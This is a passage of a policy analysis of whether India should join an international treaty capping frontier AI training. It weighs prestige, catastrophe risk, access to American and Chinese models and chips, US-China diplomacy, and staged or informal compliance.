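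It also leaves out prestige. A permanent council seat could please Indian voters far more than its practical value would suggest, while a rule that put India below China could anger them even if it did India no practical harm. Domestic politics might matter just as much. Even if the country as a whole benefited, a coalition partner whose state wanted more data centres might lose out.

Another omission is India's interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), Ajay Kumar argues that superintelligence would affect every country, including those without frontier AI. He wants India to set its own capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight as models pass each one, and to promote common safeguards abroad.

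India should count only the reduction in risk that its own membership would bring. If joining cut the risk of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and the harm was 1,000 units, that would add 2 to the right-hand side, enough to make India join at q = 0.5. The reduction is probably small while India trains no frontier models, because a treaty could protect Indians without India's signature. It would grow as more of the world's large data centres opened in India.

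### What India could do without a treaty

India's best alternative at present is continued American supply without any limits on its own AI. Pax Silica aims to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology, and in March it carried no licensing requirement (Bhandari 2026, *India Signs the Pax Silica*). Bhandari thought Washington would need to assure India that it would not withdraw the technology arbitrarily, and the Anthropic shutdown three months later showed why. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top official, told Seth that American officials were considering an internal review of such models before their release, so access could become slower even without another cut-off.

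Chinese open-weight models are a good alternative in the short term, since Indian companies need no foreign permission to run them. Finke put China's best models around seven months behind the American ones in mid-2026, which is close enough for most purposes. But this works only if China stays outside the treaty or ignores it. If Beijing accepted a cap, Chinese companies would have to stop training models above it, and India would be left with those they had already published.

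India cannot turn to China for hardware either. Bhandari notes that American export controls have left Chinese companies short of chips and chip-making equipment, so they meet domestic demand before exporting. That could change in a few years, but Indian strategists would be unlikely to want to depend on Chinese chips.

Domestic models look weaker. *How to make AI safe—and free of America and China* (Hindustan Times, 2026) calls state-backed attempts to catch up with the frontier "doomed". This may be right while the leaders keep advancing, but a treaty would hold them back. Finke imagines an outsider, previously far behind, that acquires enough chips to train at the treaty's limit. He recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice so that they could stay ahead of the outsider. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. In his scenario, the NATO countries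 and China are in the agreement, so India could be such an outsider.

An agreement among the leaders would therefore make India's domestic programme more promising, which would give members more reason to restrict India's access to chips. India's two alternatives to American models would be weakest when it most needed them.

Membership of other bodies offers India influence more than computing power. China still welcomes new members to its AI organisation, WAICO, and in September Xi proposed that the BRICS countries cooperate on open-source AI, according to MK's *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not* (2026). India could take part in the BRICS work without joining WAICO, but neither group can currently supply a replacement for American chips.

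India may also overestimate what other countries will offer for its neutrality. Jha (2026), in *A buyer's market for neutrality*, argues that non-aligned countries could demand steel mills and grain during the Cold War because two blocs were competing for their loyalty, which was hard to withdraw once given. Now most governments in the region court both Washington and Beijing, so each has less to bargain with. Jha's example is G42, whose chief executive said it could not work with both sides. The company sold its Chinese investments and removed Chinese equipment, and Microsoft then invested $1.5 billion in it.

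The comparison with G42 is imperfect because India has a far larger market than the Emirates and can develop software for that market on any models it likes. But Jha's point about price seems right for chips. Pax Silica had 24 signatories by November 2026, so membership alone no longer gives India much advantage over other buyers.

### If Washington and Beijing settle the terms first

In September 2026, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two largest powers had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). Two months later in Shenzhen, they agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent counted among the main achievements of Trump's trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). India took no part in either meeting.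 A later agreement on training limits might also reach other countries as a finished text.

Indian commentators mostly disliked this kind of diplomacy. Columnist K.C. Singh (2026), in *US-China Thaw*, described India as "frozen out" by the September summit. Tewari (2026), a politician in the opposition Congress Party, warned in *Power of two, shadow of three, an order in flux* that an understanding between the two powers would put their interests ahead of India's and Brazil's and leave other countries to adapt. The complaint therefore extends beyond the government's supporters.

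Mattoo disagrees about the danger. He considers joint American and Chinese rule an illusion, because the two countries want different things in Asia and others would not follow them. He fears a series of small deals, each easy to justify, that gradually damage India's interests. AI limits could develop this way. The two governments might first agree on which incidents to report, then on shared danger thresholds, and later on which countries' chip orders to scrutinise. India would have little reason to protest at any one step, and could end up facing most of a regime it had never discussed.

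The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November also included Vladimir Putin. Hindustan Times' *Great powers deciding for others isn't multipolarity* (2026) had compared it beforehand to Yalta, the 1945 conference where three leaders shaped the post-war order. In Shenzhen, the three leaders produced a four-point declaration on UN reform, fuel supplies, legal immunity for officials and nuclear risks, but not AI.

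The New Indian Express' *Shenzhen Declaration carves clear tasks for middle powers like India* (2026) welcomed parts of the declaration but insisted that India must have a say in the rules of any new order. Hindustan Times' *Shenzhen* (2026) noted that the dialogue offered no support for India's bid for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. India has sought that seat for decades, so it may doubt promises to add it to an AI council later.

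Hasnain (2026), a retired general and the governor of Bihar, took a calmer view in *Three Powers, No Common Ground*. He saw leaders as testing possibilities rather than negotiating a settled bargain, and noted that the declaration gave little detail on commitments, verification or timing. If he is right, India still has time to influence what follows.

These are opinion articles and editorials, most of them about war, trade and India's place in the world. They show how Indian politicians and newspapers might respond to a finished AI treaty, but they are not government policy. The two writers who discuss AI at length, Kumar and Mithun MK, both want restraint. MK wrote in *The Pioneer* before the September summit that a temporary, verifiable pause should not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. Kumar argued that the United States and China "cannot write the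 rules for everyone". Both objections concern the terms and who sets them, so a treaty that gave India a real role might win their support.

A finished treaty would do badly on that count, but it could still pass the decision rule. *International Agreements on AI Safety* predicts that an agreement between the two leading countries would give others a powerful incentive to sign. If both enforced it, the chance of exclusion might rise to p = 0.7. India would then gain 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 by joining, more than the cost of 10, even if the treaty offered it no benefit. Any Indian government would find it painful to defend joining on these terms in Parliament, and India's refusal of the test-ban treaty suggests that it might accept some losses rather than join.

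India could also obey the limits without signing, as it does with nuclear testing. It could announce that no Indian developer would train above the cap for now and ask for continued chip supplies in return. India would give up little while its developers were far below the cap. The founders would get most of the restraint they wanted, but no right to inspect Indian data centres.

If the founders wanted more than that, they could leave parts of the treaty open to negotiation. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and moving to the full restrictions in stages. India could join at the first stage, when membership would require little of it, and help negotiate the cap before it took effect. An empty council seat would be less useful if the two founders had already set the cap, the inspection rules and the list of exemptions.
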